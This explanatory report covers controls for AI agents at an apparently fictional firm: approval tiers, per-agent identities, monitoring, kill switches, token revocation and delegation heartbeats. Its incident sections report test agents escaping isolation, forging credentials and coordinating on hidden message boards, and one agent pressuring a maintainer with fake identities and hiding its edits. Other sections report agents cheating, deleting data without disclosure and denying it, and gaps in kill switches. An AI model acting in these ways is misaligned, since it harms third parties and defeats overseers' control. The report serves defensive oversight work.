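Requiring a person's approval makes agents slower and more expensive to use, when companies bought them to save time, but approval by software adds less delay and expense. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and about as long again to verify the approval, not counting the time a person needs to decide. Jing's fixed rules made no calls to a language model, whereas asking a model cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

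A company can lose more from wrongly blocked work than from running the checks. Jing's full system stopped six of 54 legitimate tasks. The rules had allowed all six, but the sandbox gave the agent access to fewer folders than the rules did. A company could avoid many such refusals by making its controls consistent.

Most actions don't need a second party at all. UT Austin sorts them by their consequences and by how easily someone can reverse them. Applied to Tarrant, the levels might be:

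| Type of action | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open an invoice | Narrow permissions |
| Reversible and private | Draft a payment | Permissions and a record of changes |
| Reversible and shared | Mark an invoice as matched | Notify the staff |
| Consequential outside the company | Pay Kessel | Approval of the exact action |
| Destructive or irreversible | Delete a supplier's history | Approval by two people |

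UT Austin would have a person approve every action at the fourth level. This is cautious and suits a company that makes a few payments a week, but approving 300 invoices at the end of the quarter would probably cause the fatigue that makes human approval unreliable. At first, Tarrant could let software authorise only small routine payments to existing suppliers, then raise the limit as evidence accumulates. Jarmak likewise recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time.

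The agent that writes an action must not decide its level, or a hijacked drafting agent could label a payment as routine. It could also split £18,400 into payments too small to need human approval. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway counters splitting by adding up recent actions. By default, it requires a fresh approval once a user's agents exceed five actions (not counting reads) or $200 within ten minutes. Tarrant would need a higher limit but could use the same method.

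The approval process also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Jing's system treats silence as a refusal, and UT Austin warns against treating an approver's absence as consent. If the person who approves large payments is away on Friday, Kessel isn't paid until Monday.

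## Agents that misbehave under their own valid identity

Most actions by Tarrant's agents don't go through the approving agent, because nobody would require a second signature for opening a file. Suppose that one night the reading agent can't find the purchase order for an invoice. It searches the shared drive, opens some staff contracts saved there by mistake, and emails three suppliers to ask whether the order was theirs. Each service checks the agent's certificate and accepts the request, because the agent has permission to search the drive and send email.

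The agent's identity still helps, because its permissions don't cover payments or supplier records. Owen can also see in the log which agent sent the emails and withdraw its credential. But neither the certificate nor the log shows whether anyone at Tarrant wanted the agent to write to suppliers.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls it an authority failure when an agent uses access it already has to do more than anyone intended. In a containment failure, the agent defeats the controls meant to limit its access. AI developers and testers reported both kinds of failure in the summer of 2026.

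### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Bhushan and the opening summary of AISI's report describe a single challenge, but the report's detailed account and the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes describe two.

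The agents reached the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because AISI had given them open access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. After someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

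Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often agents misbehave, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Anyone watching from GitHub would have seen these agents as one account holder, but AISI had its own record of each run.

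A faulty prompt partly explains the behaviour, because in a number of runs it led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the task. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert. It is now adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

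### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a containment failure during a test of how well its models could exploit software. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they got out through a confused deputy, a shared internal service that had more access than they did. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

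These agents used other people's credentials and forged administrator credentials for the internal service. An agent that goes rogue under its own identity can therefore start spoofing others, after which the name in the log may be wrong.

They also used the shared service as a message board. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything. If the agent's tools had required a signed approval from a named authoriser, the message would have had no effect on them. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, so responders needed to identify the instances involved as well as the model.

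OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, after an outage, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared service, but its leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The agents soon set up a new message board. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, an alert about unusual credential use led investigators to the agents.

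OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the main model involved, delayed its largest training runs and strengthened the isolation of its test systems. It now requires automated systems to monitor its more capable models' reasoning whenever those models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

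OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had live access by mistake, so they didn't have to break out of any isolation.

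For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They responded differently as evidence grew that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better.

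Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to act harmfully for a narrow goal. The later account is more convincing, because the false prompt can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

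Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later resumed them with software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured.

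### What carries over to ordinary companies

The law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More disclosures followed in August, and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar incidents involving models from Meta and Moonshot. But all of these incidents happened in tests, under conditions that most companies will never create.

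Tarrant doesn't ask its agents to break into computers, and it keeps the models' normal safeguards, which the testers deliberately reduced in their tests. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it repeated its test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic adds that cyber evaluations favour persistence and run many thousands of times, so they are unusually likely to bring out such behaviour. The security executives quoted in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) also think the test conditions differ greatly from ordinary use, but they regard the incidents as a warning.

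Excess access and mistaken beliefs about isolation can also occur in an ordinary company. It is easy to give an agent more access than its task needs, and Tarrant might tell an agent that it is working on a test copy of the supplier database when somebody has connected the agent to the live one.

Impossible tasks are also a risk at Tarrant. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. At Tarrant, the equivalent is an invoice whose purchase order doesn't exist. An agent with no acceptable way to give up may keep looking in places it shouldn't, so Tarrant should let the reading agent return such an invoice to Ruth as unmatched and count the job as finished.

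Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users' public posts, which provide some evidence that agents overstep in ordinary work, without anyone asking them to attack anything. Of these reports, 17.2% involve destructive actions, 6.6% unauthorised access and 1.4% misuse of credentials, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. They also can't be used to estimate how common misbehaviour is, because people rarely post about an agent that did its job.

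### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, comes closer to a rate. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
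| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with whatever scores its work, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

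The gap between Astra and Grok is far too large to be chance, but the smaller gaps are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a difference of a few points isn't a good reason for a company to choose one model over another. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to hijack. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, although several of them cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Tarrant should look at both results, because the reading agent opens documents from strangers all day.

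An agent may also behave worse in a group than it does alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When they saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. If Tarrant's approving agent refuses a payment that the drafting agent split to stay under a limit, other agents could learn the trick from the refused draft, so it would be better to keep refused drafts where only people can read them.

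### Signals of misbehaviour

Asking an agent whether it misbehaved is unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. So the evidence has to come from logs that the agent can't edit.

Such logs are often good enough if somebody reads them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that predates the July incidents, found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Anthropic's experience supports this. It found all three of its incidents within a day of starting its search, although the earliest dated from April and the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing.

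The most direct check compares what an agent does with the purpose its owner declared when registering it. For example, an agent registered to read invoices and find matching orders has no reason to open staff contracts. Anthropic asks its outside testers to run a similar monitor, which is given the scope of the exercise and watches the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The declared purpose must be specific, because hardly any action would conflict with "helps the finance team". The check also requires a list of agents, but according to an executive quoted by Alspach, many organisations have no reliable record of where their agents operate.

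A monitor can sometimes detect misbehaviour from an unfamiliar tool or destination, without judging the agent's purpose. Data leaving through an anonymity network triggered AISI's alert, and unusual use of credentials triggered OpenAI's. But a familiar destination isn't necessarily safe. AISI's agents needed internet access to download tools, and the same access let them post messages to strangers, so a monitor should distinguish between reading a site and posting to it.

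Usage limits can both stop an agent and raise an alarm. They should cover money, computing time and the number of requests. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of its incident, and heavy agent traffic had taken the shared service offline two weeks before the decisive alert. If the reading agent usually handles an invoice in two minutes and has now spent three hours on one, it is probably stuck, and Owen should check it before it tries an unexpected workaround.

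A decoy credential is a key that looks useful but gives no access. Owen could leave one called "payroll-admin" in a folder that the reading agent can search. No legitimate task needs it, so any attempt to use it deserves attention. If he plants a different decoy in each agent's folders, the key also shows where the caller found it, even if the caller has switched to somebody else's identity. OpenAI's agents tested exposed credentials that they had found online, so a decoy among them might have given an early warning.

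*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses the same idea to measure cheating. People and language models can both be unreliable at recognising a cheat, so the benchmark's tasks contain planted shortcuts, and software can detect when an agent takes one. This method misses agents that misbehave without using what was planted. The reading agent, for example, could email all of Tarrant's suppliers without touching the decoy.

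### A baseline for each agent

Many monitoring tools learn an account's normal behaviour, called a baseline, and flag departures from it. This works much better when each agent has its own identity. Suppose the drafting agent calls the payment service sixty times a day and the reading agent has never called it. A single call from the reading agent would stand out immediately under its own identity, but would look like another routine call if all four agents shared the "finance-bot" account.

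Owen can divide the record further, because the tokens already distinguish the reading agent's nightly sorting, which it does under its own permissions, from its work for Ruth. The two should have separate baselines. A new version of the agent also needs a new baseline, because a different model may use the same tools differently.

If an agent has misbehaved from the start, a baseline built from its past behaviour will treat the misbehaviour as normal. The reading agent wouldn't stand out for opening staff contracts, for example, if it had done so every night since its first day. Comparing the agent with its peers doesn't necessarily solve this. Tarrant could compare each of its forty readers with the other thirty-nine, which would expose one bad copy. But Vaid's results suggest that a shortcut could spread until most of the readers used it, and the comparison would then flag a reader that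 still did the job properly.

Baselines work least well for an agent whose tasks change daily. The orchestrating agent might chase a late delivery on Monday, compare insurance quotes on Tuesday and collect tax guidance on Wednesday, using new websites and tools each time. If Tarrant flags every new destination, Owen gets alarms every day and soon ignores them. If it flags only extreme departures from the baseline, a hijacked agent can send data to a new address unnoticed.

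For such an agent, it makes more sense to compare each action with the current task than with last month's activity. The login service could issue a token for the insurance job that covers only reading websites and writing to one folder, so an attempt to email a customer list would stand out even on the agent's first day. Somebody other than the agent has to set that scope and will sometimes get it wrong. Tarrant can also set alarms for a few actions that should be rare in any task, such as using a credential it never issued to the agent, changing permissions or sending files to a new recipient outside the company.

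## How a per-agent kill switch works

When an alarm identifies a misbehaving agent, somebody has to stop it. Suppose Tarrant has added a fifth agent, the catalogue agent, which corrects entries in a database of 10,000 plumbing parts. One morning it starts replacing two good descriptions per second with wrong ones. Owen wants to stop it while the other four agents keep paying suppliers.

The means to stop an agent are often missing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the usual gap was technical capacity, not legal authority. The 80% figure is probably too high for AI systems in general, because faults that are stopped early are rarely recorded as incidents.

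### Six places to stop one agent

Each time the catalogue agent acts, its software consults a language model and then calls a tool. The call passes through a tool gateway and across the network to the parts database, along with the agent's credential. Owen can interrupt this at six places:

| Where Owen acts | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | New decisions by the model | Scripts and jobs that the agent has already started |
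| The agent's process | That running copy | Other copies, programs it launched, and any automatic restart |
| Credentials | Requests to services that know of the revocation | Requests to services that still accept the old token, and work that needs no credential |
| Tool gateway | Calls that pass through the gateway | Calls that go around it, for example with a forgotten API key |
| Network | Traffic to and from the agent's machine | Work on the machine itself, and jobs already running elsewhere |
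| Receiving system | Everything sent to that system under the agent's identity | The agent's actions in other systems |

Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and wants a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop it at each site. For example, the catalogue agent might have written a script that rewrites all the remaining descriptions. The script doesn't call the model, so it would keep running after Owen cut off the agent's model calls.

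Owen should end the agent's processes through the operating system and check there that they have gone, because the agent's software may report this wrongly. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that a background task's ID can refer to a wrapper, a small program that launches the real one. The agent's software may then report that the task has stopped while the real program is still running.

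The same tests showed why a block inside a single tool is weak. When the file tool blocked a write, the agent could write the file through the shell instead. Li and colleagues tested whether such barriers hold and did not measure how often agents get past them, but a kill switch has to work when one does.

Revoking credentials also has gaps. SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) reports Orchid's claim that two-thirds of nonhuman accounts exist only inside individual applications, where standard identity tools can't reach them. Orchid sells identity software to address this problem, so it has a commercial interest in the figure. But if somebody once gave the catalogue agent a local account on the parts database, revoking its tokens at the login service would leave that account open.

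A block at the receiving system is called a fence. The parts database keeps a list of withdrawn identities and rejects anything sent under them, whether it comes from the agent, a script or a thief with a copied token. If the list also includes the agent's generation number, Owen can later bring back a repaired version under the same name while the database keeps rejecting the old one. A fence is the most dependable way to stop the damage because it acts at the system where the damage would happen. But Owen needs one at every system the agent can change, so he needs a complete list of those systems.

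### Why agents that share a credential can't be stopped separately

If all five agents used the "finance-bot" account, the parts database would receive the same key from each, so it could only refuse all five or none.

Owen could try to work around this by ending the catalogue agent's process, but any copy or script that has the key could still use it. He could block the agent's network address, but that would also block the other agents if they share a server. Or he could give the other four agents a new key and then cancel the old one, but he would be doing the work of separating their identities in a hurry, while the catalogue agent overwrites two descriptions a second.

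A kill switch can single out one agent or user only if the system can tell it apart from the others. Perez describes a much larger case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. For a similar reason, revoking every Drift token cut off the real chatbot along with the thieves.

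The model account needs the same separation. If all of Tarrant's agents use one key for the model provider, cancelling that key stops every agent. A model gateway can solve this by authenticating each agent separately and not sharing the provider's key with any of them.

### The stop, step by step

With separate identities, Owen can stop the catalogue agent in eight steps:

1. **Name the agent.** He finds its exact identifier in the registry, along with its running copies, accounts, schedules and the systems it can reach.
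2. **Block new authority.** The issuing service and the login service refuse to give this agent new credentials or renew old ones.
3. **Fence its tools.** The tool gateway and the parts database refuse its requests.
4. **Revoke its credentials.** These include its certificate, its tokens, and any API keys or local accounts it has in other systems.
5. **End its processes.** This covers every copy and every program that a copy launched. (Sub-agents need stopping too, which is harder.)
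6. **Cancel its schedules.** Owen removes nightly jobs, queued tasks and any rule that starts the agent when something happens, such as the arrival of a new price list.
7. **Preserve the evidence.** He locks the logs and keeps the agent's instructions, memory files and software version.
8. **Verify the stop.** Someone checks, from outside the agent, that it can no longer act.

Owen blocks new credentials first because companies build agents to recover from interruptions. If he revoked the existing credential before doing this, the agent's software would treat the loss as an ordinary expiry and request a replacement. The issuing service would check the program, find it unchanged and supply one. If he ended the process first, the server might restart it automatically, and the new copy would also receive a credential.

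The fence comes before revocation because it takes effect immediately in the system where the harm is occurring, while a revocation may take minutes to reach every service. The fence also gives Owen time to search for stray copies and scripts, which can do little harm while it is in place.

Schedules are easy to forget because nothing looks wrong after the processes end. Li and colleagues point out that an agent's schedules outlive its session. A job that starts at two in the morning would be blocked from using the new credentials, but it could still do damage with an old API key left on the server.

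Preserving evidence is left until step 7 so that it never delays the stop, but ending a process erases its working memory. If the fence is holding, Owen should therefore save a copy of that memory just before step 5. He should also rely mainly on logs from the gateway and the database, because an agent may be able to write its own audit log. Li and colleagues list this among the problems for which ordinary operating systems have no ready defence.

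To check that the agent has been stopped, Owen can send a harmless request under its identity to each system on his list and confirm that every one refuses it. He should also look for new changes in the database itself, since some requests may have been in progress when he blocked the agent's access. He shouldn't accept a "task stopped" message from the agent's software as proof.

Owen should use a prepared script for steps 2 to 4. It could complete them in a few seconds once given the agent's identifier, leaving him to think about the steps that need judgement.

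### How quickly a revocation takes effect

Tarrant's login service signs its tokens, so the parts database can check a token without contacting the login service. This makes checking fast, but the database will accept a revoked token because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the database can check each token with the login service, or the login service can notify the database when it revokes one. Otherwise, the token works until it expires.

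With lookup on every call, the database sends the token to the login service to check that it is still active before acting, so a revocation takes effect on the next request. OAuth's standard format for this check is called token introspection. Every call then requires an extra exchange, and the login service must always be available. Many services reduce the load by caching each answer, but if the database caches it for 30 seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to 30 seconds.

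Okta, which sells login and identity services, offers a more detailed lookup. It checks whether a particular agent, acting for a particular user, may take this action on this resource at this moment. In Okta's example, a procurement agent can approve an invoice only up to the current approval limit of the person it acts for. The lookup also reflects changes unrelated to rogue agents, such as a contractor leaving a project.

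With pushed notice, the login service notifies other services of the revocation. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends signed security events to subscribed systems. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines particular events, including one for a revoked session. When Owen revokes the catalogue agent's access, the login service sends this event to the parts database, which checks the signature and ends the agent's sessions.

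A notice can arrive within seconds without adding a lookup to every request. But each service has to subscribe, recognise which agent the notice refers to, and have software that acts on it. The notice describes what has happened and the receiving service decides how to respond, so a service that only logs the notice doesn't stop the agent.

Short expiry requires no message. If tokens last five minutes and the login service stops renewing them, the agent's access ends within five minutes, even at services that don't support Shared Signals. Short expiry is a good backstop for the other two methods, but it is slow on its own.

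The delay can be turned into a number of actions:

`actions before the stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)`

Propagation time is the delay between Owen's order and the moment the agent can no longer act. Suppose the monitor takes 60 seconds to notice the bad descriptions and Owen takes 300 seconds to decide. At two writes a second, the results are:

| How the stop takes effect | Propagation time | Writes before the stop |
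|---|---|---|
| The gateway blocks the agent | 1 second | 2 × (60 + 300 + 1) = 722 |
| A 5-minute token expires | Up to 300 seconds | Up to 2 × (60 + 300 + 300) = 1,320 |
| A 60-minute token expires | Up to 3,600 seconds | Up to 2 × (60 + 300 + 3,600) = 7,920 |

The last two figures assume that the agent renewed its token just before Owen gave the order. On average, the token would be halfway through its life, so the agent would make 1,020 writes with the 5-minute token and 4,320 with the 60-minute one. Tarrant could still lose most of its catalogue if it relied on a 60-minute token.

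With a fast gateway, the agent makes 720 of its 722 writes before the order, while the monitor is detecting the problem and Owen is deciding what to do. An instant gateway would therefore prevent only the last two. Letting software suspend the agent's writes as soon as the alarm goes off, with Owen deciding afterwards whether to restore them, would help far more. This would remove the 300 seconds Owen takes to decide and reduce the total to 122 writes.

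At this rate, an agent could make up to 3,722 writes before OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for responding to its most severe alerts. That is far too long when an agent is overwriting records, though it may suit an investigation into a training run.

Tarrant can also lower the action rate in advance. If the database accepted only one write from the catalogue agent every ten seconds, about 36 bad descriptions would get through before the gateway blocked the agent. But correcting all 10,000 entries would then take nearly 28 hours instead of about 83 minutes. A limit this strict makes more sense for payments or deletions than for product descriptions.

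### Failing open and failing closed

If the parts database cannot reach the login service to check whether a token is still active, it can either accept the token anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

Failing open keeps Tarrant working through an outage, but it also lets an agent that Owen has just revoked keep running. This gives an attacker a reason to cause an outage, and an agent might cause one by accident, as OpenAI's agents did. If a runaway agent can overload the service that would revoke it, failing open prevents the kill switch from stopping it.

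If agents fail closed, however, anyone who can take down the login service can stop them all at once, and so can an ordinary fault. An outage on the morning of a payment run would leave every supplier unpaid.

A single rule for all actions seems unnecessary. The payment service should fail closed, since a payment can wait. The mail server could reasonably let the reading agent open routine invoices for another ten minutes based on its last successful check. It should not do this for confidential files, because refusing access after the outage can't undo a leak. If a service fails open, short-lived tokens limit the consequences, because the service can still read a token's expiry time without contacting another system.

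Pushed notices can fail open unintentionally. If the parts database receives nothing from the login service, either nobody has revoked anything or the connection has broken. The login service can send regular test messages so that the database can detect a broken connection when they stop and switch to lookups.

### Authority that lapses unless someone renews it

A dead-man's switch works without anyone having to deliver a stop order. The name comes from controls on trains and machinery that stop the machine when the operator lets go. Similarly, an agent is given authority for a short period, and that authority ends unless something outside the agent renews it.

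Tarrant could give the catalogue agent permission to write for 60 seconds at a time. Every 30 seconds or so, a separate monitor would check for open alerts and renew the permission if it found none. If the monitor raised an alert, crashed or lost its connection, the permission would run out. At two writes a second, the agent could make at most 120 writes after the last renewal.

A dead-man's switch works only if renewing the agent's token depends on a check that the agent doesn't control. A short expiry time isn't enough, because the agent's own software can renew an ordinary token indefinitely. A rogue agent with a five-minute token can therefore keep working all day.

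The agent mustn't control the clock either. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents accepted a time returned by a tool, so a false time could make an agent treat an expired permission as valid. The parts database should check the expiry time against its own clock.

The design always fails closed, which makes it a poor fit for some work. If Owen had to renew every agent by hand, they would stop whenever he was in a long meeting, and he would soon start renewing them without checking them. An automated check avoids both problems, but then a fault in the monitor stops healthy agents. The design seems worth the trouble for agents that can spend money or delete data, but hard to justify for one that only reads the parts catalogue.

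### Responses short of termination

An alarm may be false, and ending an agent's process can waste hours of work. A company can choose a milder response while someone investigates.

In read-only mode, the parts database answers the catalogue agent's queries but rejects its changes. This mode suits the present problem well, but it would be the wrong choice for an agent that might be leaking confidential prices, because reading the prices is part of the harm. The database itself has to enforce the restriction, since an agent may be able to get around a limit in one of its tools.

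A paused agent takes no new actions but keeps its place in the task. Li and colleagues compared five widely used agent systems and found no documented way to suspend a live run in any of them. The systems' checkpoints could restore earlier code or conversation, but this doesn't pause a run. Owen could instead freeze the agent's process through the operating system or have the gateway hold the agent's next tool call.

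Resuming a hijacked agent's saved session could bring back the attacker's instruction if the agent had altered the session record. All three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested loaded a forged entry in a saved session as if the user had written it. After a suspected hijacking, Tarrant should therefore restart the agent from its approved instructions, even if that means repeating some work.

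Quarantine cuts the agent off from real tools, other agents and the network, but keeps it available for study. Investigators might connect it to a copy of the catalogue to see whether it repeats the mistake. Termination ends the process and permanently withdraws the agent's authority, so a repaired version needs new approval.

Even a justified stop can leave data half changed. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act requires a way to halt a high-risk system in a "safe state", but such rules seldom define that state. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a process plant, where operators must shut equipment down in sequence. The catalogue agent can usually be stopped at once, like the escalator. But if it moves a part to a new category by deleting the old entry and then creating another, a stop between the two steps would leave the part missing from the catalogue.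 The database can prevent this by treating both steps as one transaction.

### Kill switches on sale in late 2026

CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for securing agents. Two months earlier, SiliconANGLE had reported that a CrowdStrike representative said the company had no kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect.

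At launch, CrowdStrike's AI kill switch blocked an agent's access to its AI models, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). It works through CrowdStrike's AI gateway or another company's gateway connected to the agent. CrowdStrike was still developing wider controls for cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers. It also planned to add a way to terminate agents on endpoints, the computers where they run, but had given no date.

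CrowdStrike (2026) goes further on its autumn release page, stating that the switch "terminates malicious agents in real time" and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation. However, it also warns that the page may describe unreleased features. In its shorter launch summary, which is closer to the EconoTimes account, the company describes control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment. A buyer should therefore count on the model block and ask for a demonstration of everything else.

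For Tarrant, the model block would prevent the catalogue agent from making new decisions but wouldn't stop a script it had already launched. Owen would also still need time to decide whether to use the block. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) reports that software can detect the activity, but a person must decide to cut the agent off and to reinstate it. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). Kaushik adds that its value depends on how quickly a company detects the problem and which of its systems the switch covers.

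Okta's kill switch blocks an agent's access to resources instead of its model calls. An administrator revokes the agent in Okta's console, which cuts it off from all connected resources in a single action. Okta lists this feature as generally available, and a version that triggers automatically when an agent's risk score rises as "coming soon". Okta advises using the switch when a compromise is suspected, without waiting for confirmation.

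The switch covers only agents that connect through Okta, and Okta itself says most agents in production bypass any governed identity layer. If the catalogue agent also had a database password in a configuration file, revoking the agent in Okta's console would leave the password working. Okta sells a partial remedy, a proxy between agents and their tools that authenticates and logs every call.

Orchid's product, which the company extended in September 2026, offers a wider range of responses. SC Media reports that a security team can change an agent's permissions, revoke its credentials, suspend a workflow or use an application-level kill switch. This could help with in-application accounts that central identity tools miss. The published account includes no test of how well the controls work.

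Okta's announcement doesn't state how long a revocation takes to reach every connected service, so a customer has to measure it. Tarrant could set up a test agent that writes one harmless record a second to each system, order a stop, and count the records that arrive afterwards. If the parts database accepts two more records and the warehouse system accepts 240, Owen knows that the warehouse system needs a fence.

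## Stopping an agent that has delegated work

The catalogue agent may have passed work to other agents before Owen stops it, and each of those agents has its own identity and credential. Suppose five agents can write to Tarrant's parts database:

- A is the catalogue agent, which Owen authorised.
- B rewrites descriptions. A started it.
- C looks up measurements. A started it, but it also works for D.
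- D is the buying agent, which records delivery times. Owen authorised it separately.
- E belongs to Kessel and fills in the details of Kessel's valves, with permission from B.

In the delegation graph below, each arrow, or edge, means "gave authority to":

```
Owen → A → B → E
Owen → A → C
Owen → D → C
```

When Owen stops A, B and E should stop too, because all their authority came through A. C should go on working for D.

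### Three wrong results

If agent A delegates work to agent B and is then stopped, B may carry on, because its token has its own expiry time and doesn't depend on A. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) calls an agent that carries on like this a zombie. In one of the paper's tests, five worker agents made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after their orchestrating agent stopped running, and their tokens had almost an hour left.

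C has two parents, so if the software stops everything below A in the graph, it may stop C while D still needs it. This method would be correct if every agent had only one parent.

E may come back later. Suppose Kessel's server is down for maintenance when Owen stops A. When it restarts two hours later, E resumes work with a credential it had saved to disk, which still looks valid because nobody revoked it by name. Zhu and Wang's ledger, which tracks authority across copies of an agent, handles this problem by recording a cut at the revoked ancestor. When a descendant next tries to act, the ledger checks whether its authority depends on anything behind the cut. This works only on systems that consult the ledger.

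Owen could instead wait for every agent to confirm that it has stopped, but *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) points out that a single offline agent can then make the whole revocation hang or fail open.

### Heartbeats from parent to child

Deochake's scheme extends the dead-man's switch to an agent's descendants. A child can act only while it can show recent proof that its parent is still authorised. The proof is a heartbeat, a short message that the parent signs every few seconds:

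1. When A starts B, it gives B a credential tied to A's heartbeat key.
2. Every 10 seconds, A signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current time interval and sends it to its children.
3. When B wants to write to the parts database, the database sends it a random number. B signs this number together with A's latest heartbeat.
4. The database checks both signatures, checks that B's credential belongs with A's heartbeat key, and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent.

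When Owen stops A, the heartbeats stop too. B's last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and the database refuses B without anyone having to message B or the database. E's saved credential is useless after two hours for the same reason.

The longest time that an orphaned child can keep acting is:

`maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error`

With Deochake's recommended settings and a clock error of one second, this is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. At two writes a second, B could make at most 82 writes after A's last heartbeat. With a newly issued one-hour token, it could make 7,200. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over one-hour tokens, but the improvement over five-minute tokens would be about 7.5-fold.

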